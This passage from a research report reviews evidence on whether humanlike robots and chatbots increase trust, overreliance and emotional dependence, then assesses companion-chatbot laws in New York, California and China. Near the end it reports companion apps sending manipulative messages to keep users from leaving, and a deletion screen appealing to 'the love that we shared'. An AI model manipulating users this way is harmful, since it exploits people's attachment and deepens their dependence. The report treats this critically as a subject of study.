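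Two participants scored high on attachment at the first measurement and stayed high. Both had interacted with the robot's emotive version, but this could be chance. The emotive group was larger, so two strongly attached people would both fall in it about half the time even if the robot's behaviour had no effect on attachment. The researchers first measured attachment after the fourth session, two weeks in, so the study can't show how quickly the two became attached.

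Two other comparisons point in opposite directions. Laban and colleagues describe a workplace study in which employees felt a stronger connection with Misty, a well-being coaching robot that looks like a machine, than with QTrobot, a coaching robot that looks like a child. A month-long study by Bickmore and Picard from 2005 used an animated character on a screen instead of a robot. According to *Perceived human-robot relational structures*, people who talked daily to a version that remembered personal details and showed empathy trusted it more, and were keener to continue, than people with a version that kept to the task.

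Misty and QTrobot differ in looks, while Bickmore and Picard's versions differed in how they treated the user. Kirk's steering vector also changed how the AI treated the user, and both changes increased people's wish for more interaction. Humanlike behaviour towards the user may therefore matter more for attachment than a humanlike body. However, Bickmore and Picard's result is a level measured after one month, so we can't tell from it whether attachment grew faster or would eventually reach a higher level.

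### Following a robot that is wrong

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested reliance on a robot's advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could make mistakes, and they did not learn during the task which answers were right.

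In the first experiment, 135 participants changed their answers in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether a life-sized humanoid stood in the room or appeared on a screen. Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their final answers were right only 53.8% of the time.

The second experiment, with 423 people online, compared three robots.

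| Robot | Changed answer when it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke, gestured and reacted to choices | 67.9% |
| Machine with a camera that spoke and reacted in the same words | 68.9% |
| The same machine, giving its verdict in a text box | 65.1% |

Sociable speech added three or four percentage points, and a humanlike body added nothing further. The effect on the decision to fire was even weaker, with a borderline result for the humanoid and no significant result for the talking machine. The plain machine introduced the task aloud, which is itself a humanlike cue, so a silent machine might have had less influence.

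Most of the overreliance had other causes. People who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer (about 50% confident) than those who kept theirs (about 67%). Participants also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, and those who rated it as more intelligent deferred more often. Because the experiment had 12 rounds and no feedback, it measured something close to a starting level of reliance, which was high for every design.

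*Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023) appears to separate trust from reliance, but it compares machines with a supposed person rather than one robot with another. The researchers asked 100 people to identify the emotions in photographs of faces. For each photograph, a partner announced how long it would take to answer, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the participant chose whether to leave the question to the partner. The partner was supposedly an AI, a small robot or a person. Participants rated the AI and the robot as equally humanlike, so the researchers combined those two groups and compared them with the supposed person.

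Humanlikeness in this sense raised trust slightly (β = 0.16, p = 0.01), and its effect on reliance was not clearly different from zero (β = 0.12, p = 0.07). The standardised coefficient, β, is the number of standard deviations the outcome changes by when the cause changes by one standard deviation. The two coefficients are close, so the study doesn't establish that humanlikeness affects trust but not reliance. The analysis also used 120 averages from just six groups of people, which may make the p-values smaller than they should be.

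The averages for each partner are better evidence that trust is not the same as reliance. People left 28% of the questions to the robot, more than to the AI (19%) or the person (22%), but gave the robot the lowest trust ratings. Waiting had a far larger effect than the type of partner, lowering both trust (coefficient −0.73) and reliance (−0.72). If chatbot users react the same way, a pause added to make replies look human could reduce reliance.

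A robot's record of working well may do more to increase reliance than demonstrations of its skill or reports from other users. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) had 110 people imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they could enjoy an excursion or make a dull drive to check on the cat. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. Before the failures, trust rose quickly and people checked less and less, while the demonstrations and reports had little lasting effect. The study did not vary how humanlike the robot was, but its result shows why a trial of humanlike cues has to hold ability constant.

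### Losing trust more slowly

Humanlike design might also affect how dependence ends. In *Almost Human* (2016), Ewart de Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers fell less as the advice got worse, an effect the researchers called "trust resilience". The effect was stronger when people were more uncertain, and the difference between advisers largely disappeared when they all tried to repair trust as a person would.

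The growth curve describes only how dependence builds up, so it has no term for this. In the earlier example with recovery, doubling the weekly hazard raised the number of people dependent at any one time from 150 to 200. Halving the recovery rate, from 5% to 2.5% a week, has the same effect. A cue that only slowed recovery could add as many dependent users as one that doubled the speed of onset. A study that ended before anybody had a reason to leave would not detect this. But De Visser's team measured trust in advice over a short task, and nobody has shown that emotional dependence on a chatbot fades more slowly for the same reason.

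Other experiments give some support. Haresamudram's team cites one in which people's trust in a speaker with a "smiling" voice stayed high despite evidence that the speaker was untrustworthy. Holbrook and colleagues cite another in which a robot that made a mistake and reacted with humanlike emotion seemed more trustworthy than a neutral robot that made no mistakes.

But people may keep following a faulty machine without much humanlike encouragement. Ullrich and colleagues describe an evacuation experiment in which people followed a guide robot through smoke even after it had failed in a demonstration, and even when they noticed it was going the wrong way. Alipour and colleagues point to the argument that humanlike design can also backfire, because a very humanlike agent raises expectations it can't meet and loses trust when it falls short. People may excuse a gradual decline more easily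 than an obvious failure to do what a person could, but these experiments don't test that.

### From robots to text and voice

Chatbots lack a robot's body, which is the most obvious obstacle to applying these findings to them but may not be the most serious. Holbrook's participants deferred as readily to a robot on a screen as to one in the room, and Laban's carers saw Pepper only by video call. In Haresamudram's experiment, the agent's voice seemed to affect how people perceived it more than its body did. Findings about speech and social behaviour should therefore apply fairly well to voice assistants. The results for Furhat's faces are more relevant to companion apps with an avatar than to text-only chatbots.

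The conversations are less comparable to those with current chatbots. In the studies with Furhat and Pepper, a hidden operator triggered prepared lines, which kept the robot from misunderstanding people but also limited what it could say. A current chatbot can answer a confession in detail and ask about it the next day, which gives a bond more opportunity to develop. The weak effects found with a scripted Pepper are therefore poor evidence that warm chatbots are harmless.

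Some of these studies also involved less contact than their length in weeks suggests. Participants spent at most about an hour with van Maris's robot over eight sessions, and about 42 minutes talking and playing with Furhat over three. Kirk's participants were scheduled to talk to their AI for between 100 and 200 minutes. In Laban's study, 85% of the carers had no earlier experience with robots, whereas many people who try a new chatbot have used another one. Robots are probably more novel to their users at first, so the rate at which people lose interest in a robot may overstate how quickly they will tire of a chatbot.

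## Companion apps and chatbots in everyday use

In everyday life, unlike in most of the trials, people return to a chatbot only if they want to. So logs, surveys and online posts can show how many people come to use one for comfort and whether that use grows. The drawback is that people also choose the product, its voice and its personality.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, which no human read. Each classifier was a language model that answered one question about a conversation, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user "honey" or whether the user was seeking support.

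The team focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud in real time. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among its top 1,000 users by messages sent on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often, and some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

Emotional use was still concentrated in a small part of this group. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in over half of their conversations. In its summary of the research, OpenAI calls emotional engagement rare, which is fair as a proportion, but ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so one user in a thousand would be more than 400,000 people.

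The classifiers detect emotional language, but a person can call a chatbot "sweetie" without needing it. In the 4,076 responses to the survey that accompanied the analysis, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did were more likely to express affection or seek support in their conversations, so the classifiers pick up something about how people see the chatbot, though it is less clear how far that amounts to emotional dependence.

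In everyday use, emotional cues are more common in voice conversations than in text, but most of this gap probably comes from who chooses to speak, and about what. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in speech as in text. Those users chose whether to speak or type, and someone who wants company may prefer to speak. When the same team randomly assigned text or voice in the 981-person trial, the results were mixed, and ChatGPT's own replies contained emotional cues more often in text than in either voice. However, the trial's short daily sessions could have understated the effect of voice.

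Phang and colleagues also followed power users for up to three months. For each user with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users showed a clear rise.

This is evidence against the idea that heavy use generally becomes more emotional, but it is weaker evidence about how dependence begins. People entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use. If that day fell in a bad week, their later conversations might have been calmer without any change in attachment. They were also already heavy users, so any rapid early growth had happened before the record started. For users whose emotional conversations increased, the team could not tell whether the cause was ChatGPT's behaviour or something in their lives.

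### Confiding in a companion

The companion app Replika has claimed more than 42 million users, according to Singapore Management University. Character.AI, where people talk to user-created characters, reportedly had 20 million monthly users.

For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in total. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

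Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their most-used character with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Asking people why they use an app may therefore miss much of the companionship they get from it. However, some participants may have been describing the character's role in a story, such as the boyfriend in a romance they were writing with it, rather than a relationship they felt they had.

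People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being, based on questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness and social support. Among them, those more willing to confide in the chatbot reported even lower well-being (a coefficient of about −0.30). Among everyone else, those more willing to confide reported slightly higher well-being (0.08). Stanford University (2026) notes that in human relationships, confiding usually goes with higher well-being. Zhang and Zhao suspect that the difference is partly because a chatbot cannot share personal information in return, as a person can.

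The finding about confiding is fragile because it rests on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. When the researchers instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already unhappy have more to confide. Among the conversations in which people revealed most about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. A single survey can't separate the effect of existing unhappiness from harm done by confiding.

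In the Character.AI survey, more intense use overall was associated with higher well-being, whereas the people who used ChatGPT most in the month-long trial ended up lonelier. But the survey's intensity score combined time spent with emotional connection and the number of characters a person talked to, and its association with well-being disappeared among people who donated their chats. The study did not measure dependence directly or compare more and less humanlike characters.

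Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined 114 chat histories from 110 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, excluding histories that consisted only of role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours related to "emotional overreliance", by which they mean turning to an AI for comfort in a way that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or reduces autonomy. Overreliance in this sense is closer to emotional dependence than to accepting wrong answers.

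At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories. That figure is not an estimate of how many users were dependent, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Behaviour | Histories containing it | Share of all 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a companion with experiences of its own | 58 | 51% |
| Sharing private life | 35 | 31% |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 19% |
| Turning to it for comfort | 16 | 14% |
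| Feeling no need to talk to others | 5 | 4% |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1% |

The most common behaviour was mostly anthropomorphism. One person, for example, asked a character to tell a story about its life as a spy. Behaviours that suggest need were much rarer. As in the ChatGPT data, they were also unevenly spread, and five histories contained 61% of the user messages that showed any of the 14 behaviours.

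Harm linked to the relationship appeared in 12 histories (10.5%). One user felt guilty about not making enough time for an AI she treated as a romantic partner, the sense of responsibility that Akbulut and colleagues had warned about. Another told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful, and it asked his name. He angrily demanded that it pretend to be human for once. He was distressed because a humanlike product failed to behave like a person, so his case could support either plainer design or a more capable companion.

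### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Dependence on general chatbots often has little to do with companionship. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four somewhat or strongly agreed that they were dependent on the chatbots.

The typical member of this group used a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. Members of the group were also more likely to report that their use had "increased a lot". Self-rated dependence correlated much more strongly with frequency of use (0.53) than with session length (0.17). In a survey of regular companion app users described in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive? How AI companions affect our mental health*, over 90% reported sessions of less than an hour, and 15% logged on every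 day. Some companion laws are based on the number of hours in a session, so they could miss many dependent users.

People may call themselves dependent because they notice how often they open the app, so the link between self-reported dependence and frequent use is partly circular. The 74 people mostly described relying on AI to pass a maths class, write code or choose a restaurant, or being unable to start a project without asking it first. Only five used chatbots for companionship, and the typical answer to a question about emotional dependence was the lowest possible.

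Milton and colleagues also asked how 15 chatbot features affected people's use. On the scale below, 3 means no effect and 5 means the feature significantly increased use.

| Feature | Correlation with self-rated dependence | Median, dependent group | Median, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates thoughts and feelings | 0.35 | 4 | 3 |
| Behaves like a person | 0.31 | 4 | 3 |
| Remembers the user or past conversations | 0.24 | 5 | 4 |
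| Seems sentient or conscious | 0.23 | 4 | 3 |
| Looks like a person | 0.20 | 3 | 3 |
| Speaks aloud | 0.19 | 4 | 3 |
| Is consistently available | 0.19 | 5 | 4 |

Only validation met the researchers' threshold for a difference between the groups, which required a fairly large effect as well as statistical significance. Humanlike behaviour may still have made a difference, since its correlation was nearly as strong as that of validation and, in a sample of this size, is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the dependent group gave the highest ratings to memory and availability, and a chatbot can have both without seeming human. All of these answers are people's own explanations of why they use a chatbot, which can be wrong.

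### Overuse and addiction

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own use as addictive. They could sort 224 of these into three types of addiction.

- **Escapist roleplay** (125 cases). People become absorbed in fictional worlds, often with several stories running at once.
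- **Pseudosocial companionship** (86 cases). People form a strong bond with a chatbot as a friend, partner or source of comfort.
- **Epistemic rabbit holes** (13 cases). The hold comes from the pursuit of knowledge and ideas.

The researchers see one mechanism behind all three, which they call the "AI Genie" because users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. The chatbot doesn't have to be humanlike for this to happen. Someone can stay up all night directing an endless story without believing they are talking to anyone. Even among people who wanted a companion, a few valued that AI, unlike a person, couldn't be hurt by anything they said.

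Humanlike cues mattered in some accounts. One user who built a chatbot version of a celebrity crush said that giving it the celebrity's voice made the situation especially difficult. People with AI companions also said constant compliments and affection were part of the attraction, although these combine humanlike warmth with agreement.

Humanlike language can also appear when people try to leave. In 2025, Character.AI's account deletion screen warned users that they would lose their characters, their memories together and "the love that we shared". If such appeals work, they would slow recovery from dependence rather than speed up its start. The wording alone doesn't show how many people it persuaded to stay.

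Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. The chatbot dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour in 55% of these and interfered with other parts of life in 32%. In 23% the person had tried and failed to cut down, and in 19% stopping caused unpleasant feelings. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again.

These accounts are compatible with the review of 12 studies that Dolan reported on, which found no proof of true attachment or a distinct addiction. Shen and colleagues searched for posts about addiction, so they can show that some people feel addicted and suffer for it, but not how common this is or whether a clinician would agree. The American psychiatric manual's proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder require at least five of nine symptoms within a year. The Reddit entries that mentioned symptoms averaged fewer than two, though people may not have listed every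 symptom they had.

Questionnaire studies haven't settled the matter either. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, scales based on addiction symptoms may not distinguish emotional dependence from reliance on AI for practical tasks. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) rated the evidence as weaker in 16 of 22 empirical studies of AI use and dependence, and moderate in the other six. One person made all the ratings, but the studies described here have similar weaknesses.

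### Time from first use to dependence

None of these studies measured how long people take to become dependent. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that many users of general-purpose chatbots turn to them for social and emotional support "within just a few days", but gives no figures. Even if that is right, seeking support from a chatbot once is only a possible first step towards depending on it.

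Users' accounts suggest that dependence often begins with unremarkable use. Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* describes an analysis of 318 Reddit posts by teenagers, many of whom had started with something that felt helpful or harmless and later struggled to stop. This fits Shi and colleagues' idea that people drift into emotional use through ordinary tasks. But people write such posts in hindsight and rarely say when each stage happened.

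Length of use is indirect evidence of how quickly people come to depend on an app. People who had used Character.AI for longer used it more intensely (a coefficient of 0.25), but were not clearly more likely to use it mainly for companionship (0.02). Among the young adults, time since first use correlated only weakly with self-rated dependence (0.21), and the typical answer was the same in both groups.

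If dependence kept growing for years, long-term users should differ more from newer ones than they do. The weak links between length of use and dependence are consistent with people settling fairly early at very different levels. Other explanations are possible, because people who lose interest leave, and Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone in their first month, when a fast-acting design would have most of its effect. Half of their sample had used the app for over a year.

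Chat histories could fill this gap if they were long enough. In the data that Nguyen and colleagues used, 63 people's histories had usable dates, and the median span from first message to last was about two and a half hours. The mean was 92 days because a few people had donated very long records. Most of the histories therefore show what someone said to a companion but are too short to show how the relationship grew.

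It would be cheaper to copy the American drug survey and ask people when they first used a chatbot and when they first felt unable to do without it. Researchers could then compare the time between the two for plain and humanlike products. Memories of dates are unreliable, but researchers would learn more about how fast dependence develops from even rough answers than from another survey of current feelings.

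### When a companion changes or closes

Companies sometimes remove a humanlike cue or withdraw an AI altogether, though not as experiments.

Both groups in OpenAI's survey reported some sensitivity to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and power users reported slightly more distress. One of the Replika and Character.AI users complained that her AI partner no longer sent her poems and flowers, but she was still talking to it. Her attachment may have survived without the cues that helped create it, or it may have begun to fade.

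The reaction can be stronger when a whole service closes. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Users described the closure as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. These users' dependence was clearly emotional, since losing an easily replaced tool would not usually cause grief.

The young adults who called themselves dependent on general chatbots expected much less trouble from losing access. When asked whether they would be unable to bear it, the typical member of the group gave the lowest possible answer. This difference may not mean that companions create deeper dependence than plain tools. Soulmate's users were reacting to a real loss, while the young adults were imagining one, and people who grieve for an app are probably more likely to take part in a study about its closure.

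To learn whether humanlike design had increased how dependent people eventually became, researchers would need to know how long the distress lasted and whether people moved to another companion, a plain chatbot or nothing. A company that changes a chatbot's personality could get closer to an answer by releasing the change to some users a few months before others and comparing how often each group returns. It would have to tell users about the test, since the change might upset them.

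### Why everyday data cannot isolate humanlike design

If users of a companion app were twice as likely as users of a plain assistant to say they would miss it badly, several things besides the app's humanlike cues could explain the difference.

Lonely people may be more likely to choose a companion app, and loneliness may also increase with use. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes exploratory evidence for both, and a meta-analysis of 21 papers cited in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found effects in both directions. Adjusting for loneliness in a single survey doesn't separate the two, because some of that loneliness may be a result of using the app.

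Adjusting for a few background facts is not enough either. On Character.AI, people with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. But that measure, together with age, gender, relationship status and length of use, explained only about 3% of the variation in who used them this way. The other factors that draw people to companion chatbots could also affect how dependent they become.

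Users also choose the humanlike cues. Scientific American reports that companion apps may charge $10 to $20 a month for more control over a companion's appearance, personality or voice, and that Replika has put relationship types such as "spouse" behind a paywall. Someone who pays for a "spouse" with a pleasant voice probably wanted a close bond already, so a survey would show a correlation between the voice and attachment even if the voice had no effect.

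Surveys of current users also miss everyone who found the app creepy or dull and deleted it. Shen and colleagues left out posts from deleted Reddit accounts, so they may have missed people who recovered and also quit Reddit. If a humanlike design drives most people away quickly but keeps a few for years, a survey of the remaining users will overstate how likely a new user is to become dependent.

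**Humanlike products also differ from general assistants in other ways.** A companion may remember more, write better stories, answer at any hour, agree with everything the user says, or allow sexual conversations that a general assistant refuses. Any of these differences could bring people back, and a company can change several of them in one update without announcing it. Zhang and colleagues had chat data covering more than two years but could not find out what Character.AI had changed in that time.

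## Laws and design changes that limit humanlike behaviour

A government or developer that wants to limit dependence on chatbots can remove humanlike cues, tell users they are talking to an AI, restrict the time they spend, or restrict who may use the product. These approaches could affect different stages in the growth of dependence.

| What the limit acts on | Example | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
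| Humanlike cues | New York's ban on simulated emotion with under-18s | starting level, rate or ceiling |
| Disclosure | a notice that the chatbot is not a person | mainly the starting level |
| Time | a reminder after two hours of use | mainly the rate |
| Who may use the product | China's ban on virtual partners for minors | how many susceptible people are exposed |

In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots at the start of September 2026. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York and California have since added stricter laws. It is too early to know how any of these laws affects dependence, so the best available evidence comes from studies of the behaviour they restrict.

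### Removing humanlike cues

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Some have little to do with seeming human, such as sexually explicit material and the promotion of self-harm. But about half are humanlike cues or close to them. From 1 January 2027, a chatbot talking to a minor may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
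- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them
- flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- use health or personal information that the user gave it more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.

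The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship, and can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

Maya, the chatbot that told Tom how long to boil an egg, would break several of these rules in one reply. It says it loves runny yolks, says it was worried, and brings up his daughter's eating from an earlier conversation. Tom is clearly an adult, but the rules would still apply to him unless the company had checked his age. The rules don't list Maya's voice, name or use of "I", although a cautious company might think the name suggests a human character.

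This choice of cues fits the evidence fairly well. In the experiments on voices and pronouns, the effects on trust and emotional dependence were small or absent. The clearest effect on attachment came from Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, in which the warmer AI claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the relationship, behaviour much like what New York's law forbids.

Such a law might reduce sadness at losing the AI by about three points out of 100, according to a rough calculation from the trial. The trial's settings ran from −1 (cold) to 1 (warm), and a typical 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28. The estimate assumes that the law would cool that model to −0.5 and that sadness changes evenly with the setting. The true figure could be quite different, because attachment peaked at a moderate setting and all the participants were British adults. The trial also couldn't establish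 whether warmth made attachment grow faster or raised the level it eventually reached, so even if the estimate is right, the law might only delay some of the attachment.

Experiments on less humanlike wording give mixed results. According to Ferrario and colleagues, a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein found that humanlike social cues in text-based chatbots slightly increased users' social responses, including trust and rapport. The effect depended on the type of cue and how structured the conversation was. If removing the cues reverses the effect of adding them, most users would respond a little less socially to a plainer chatbot.

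*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews proposals for reducing anthropomorphism and describes two experiments on wording. Araujo found that a chatbot with a human name, informal language and conversational cues seemed more humanlike than a machine-like version, but did not test these features separately. Park and colleagues found that emotionally empathetic language made a chatbot seem more human when it was openly identified as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. A rule that removed human names but allowed such language might therefore reduce perceived humanness less than intended. Neither result concerns dependence. Freire and colleagues argue that designers should judge a change by whether it reduces a particular harm, since a chatbot can seem less human without becoming safer.

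They recommend avoiding needless claims to human identity, emotions or opinions, especially where people come for important information. They do not recommend removing every humanlike cue, because some make a system easier or more comfortable to use. Pavone and colleagues, whom they cite, favour being open about what the system is while keeping a friendly tone and perhaps a simple avatar. Many users would probably prefer this to a cold chatbot, and in Kirk's trial, people found the warm AI more engaging. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that humanlike cues increased reported trust in Brazil but that some lowered it in Japan, so a single list of forbidden cues may have different effects in different countries.

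The New York law is also hard to interpret. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, told the Associated Press that several of its categories are broad or undefined. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a 15-year-old writes that she failed an exm and the chatbot answers, "That sounds hard. Do you want to go over what went wrong?", the first sentence of the answer could be a direct response or an emotional appeal.

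The restriction on memory could do more serious damage. Young adults who called themselves dependent named memory as one of the two features that most increased their use, so restricting it may well reduce dependence. But if the rule is followed literally, a tutoring chatbot could not use what a pupil told it last week about her dyslexia, and a chatbot could not take into account that a boy had mentioned suicide the day before. According to Tobey and colleagues, the laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to have procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Those procedures are much easier to carry out if the system is allowed to remember earlier signs. The attorney general can issue regulations, and it would be good to settle this conflict early.

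China's rules focus more on a design's effects than on a list of cues. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Interim Measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Companies may not cater to users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, damage users' real relationships, or design a service to replace real social contact.

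A company could comply with these rules and still give its chatbot a name, a voice and stated feelings, as long as these did not make people dependent. This should avoid banning harmless cues, but someone has to show that a particular design induces dependence, and even a trial with 2,000 participants did not settle that question. The fines are also low, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases or companies that refuse to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. For a large company, an order to stop offering the service would be a much bigger threat.

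Developers can also remove humanlike cues without a law. In its system card for GPT-4o, a document on the model's safety, OpenAI acknowledged that a humanlike voice could lead some users to become emotionally attached. Freire and colleagues report that during early testing, OpenAI's researchers noticed users telling the model things like "This is our last day together". These remarks were a good reason to run a trial, but they did not show that the voice had caused the attachment. Fang and colleagues later ran a trial and found no significant effect of voice.

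### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

All twelve state laws counted by Tobey and colleagues require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Some require one notice at the start, while others require repeated notices, often with stricter rules for minors. Washington's law also requires companies to stop a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human. Several other states require this only for minors.

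New York's earlier companion law, still in force alongside the new one, requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours during continued use. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires a clear notice if a person could be misled into thinking a companion chatbot is human, with further notices for minors. According to AI Law Wiki, these recurring notices must appear every three hours, and the law also requires reminders to take a break. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people at the start that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already clear.

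Disclosure should help people who would otherwise be deceived, for example by a customer-service chatbot with a human name and photograph. But most people who become attached to a chatbot already know what it is. Kirk's participants knew they were talking to an AI, and warmth still made them sadder to lose the AI, so attachment can form without mistaking a chatbot for a person. The trial did not compare people who received a notice with people who didn't, so it did not measure the effect of disclosure.

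Even detailed knowledge may not make people feel less close to an AI, as Nass's group would have predicted. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which students spent a week in workshops learning to program Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Afterwards, the students rated Alexa as more intelligent, felt closer to it and did not find it significantly less humanlike. People can grow fonder of something by making it, so learning how a chatbot works from a lesson or a pop-up might have a different effect, though a one-line notice at the top of the screen teaches people far less than a week of programming.

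The philosopher Jonathan Birch, as summarised by Freire and colleagues, has suggested more intrusive ways to "break the illusion". A company could give new users a short introduction to how humanlike cues affect people. It could regularly ask them to adjust the chatbot's personality, as players do with a video game character, so that they see the personality as constructed. Or the chatbot could occasionally step out of its role and explain that it is an AI playing a part.

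The second suggestion could backfire, because users might choose a personality they become more attached to. Companion apps already charge for such choices. The third would interrupt people while they are confiding in the chatbot. A reminder may be most noticeable then, but also most upsetting, as the Replika user's anger at being asked his name suggests. Freire and colleagues note that all such measures still need testing in the settings where people would use them. A useful trial would randomly assign regular users of a companion app to get reminders or not, and measure both how often they returned and what they believed about the app.

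### Limiting time and making it easy to leave

China's rules also require reminders, according to Latham & Watkins' summary. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must use pop-ups to remind them that the content comes from an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind them how long they have been using the service.

Most regular users of companion apps report sessions too short to trigger a reminder that appears after two or three hours of continuous use. Someone who opens an app twelve times a day for ten minutes each time spends two hours on it without seeing a reminder.

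In its analysis of SB 243, the California Legislature expressed concern that companion apps draw users back into conversation, and argued that for lonely people these tactics can amount to emotional manipulation and deepen dependence. But a break reminder during a long session does not address messages that bring users back the next morning. Several other states address the problem more directly by requiring companies to take reasonable measures against features that maximise minors' engagement, such as points or rewards for continued use.

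California's newer law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, goes beyond reminders. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that it will impose time limits for minors. An AI Law Wiki account written before the bill passed instead describes controls for setting such limits. A limit that parents have to switch on will reach fewer children than one that applies automatically. The law also requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and to submit to independent audits. OpenAI supported the law, saying it combines strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools".

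Even a strict cap on daily use might only slow dependence. Design A in the earlier example has a ceiling of 60 and a rate of 0.5 a week. If its users spend two hours a day on it and the rate is proportional to hours of use, a one-hour cap would halve the rate to 0.25. After four weeks, users would score 37.9 instead of 51.9, but after six months both groups would be at about 60. The cap would lower the ceiling only if it changed something else, such as how much time people spent with friends.

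There is some evidence that a cap on daily use could help. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, adults who gave up AI assistants for two weeks spent more time socialising. But giving up AI completely is a much larger change than using it for an hour less each day, and the study included no minors. Fang's trial gives weaker support for a cap, because the link it found between heavy use and worse outcomes is only a correlation.

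Another way to reduce dependence is to make conversations easier to end. China's rules require companies to offer a convenient way to exit, by button, voice command or typed keyword, and forbid them from obstructing it by continuing the conversation. Freire and colleagues describe an audit and experiments in which De Freitas and colleagues found that some companion apps send manipulative messages to keep people talking after they say goodbye. The app Flourish did not send such messages, so companies can build a companion without them.

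A rule about how apps handle users who try to leave could reduce the number of people dependent at any one time by speeding up recovery, even if dependence began just as fast. But a message that keeps someone talking for another ten minutes may have little effect on recovery. Character.AI's emotional account deletion screen is more likely to affect it, because the screen appeared when someone was trying to leave for good. China also requires companies to give advance notice when they close a service. Such notice might have given Soulmate's users more time to prepare, but it would not have prevented the loss.

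### Restricting who may use a product

China bans virtual family members and romantic partners for users under 18, and requires a guardian's consent before a child under 14 can use any other humanlike interaction service. Older minors get a special mode with time limits and reminders that the chatbot isn't real. Parents can also block particular characters or restrict spending.

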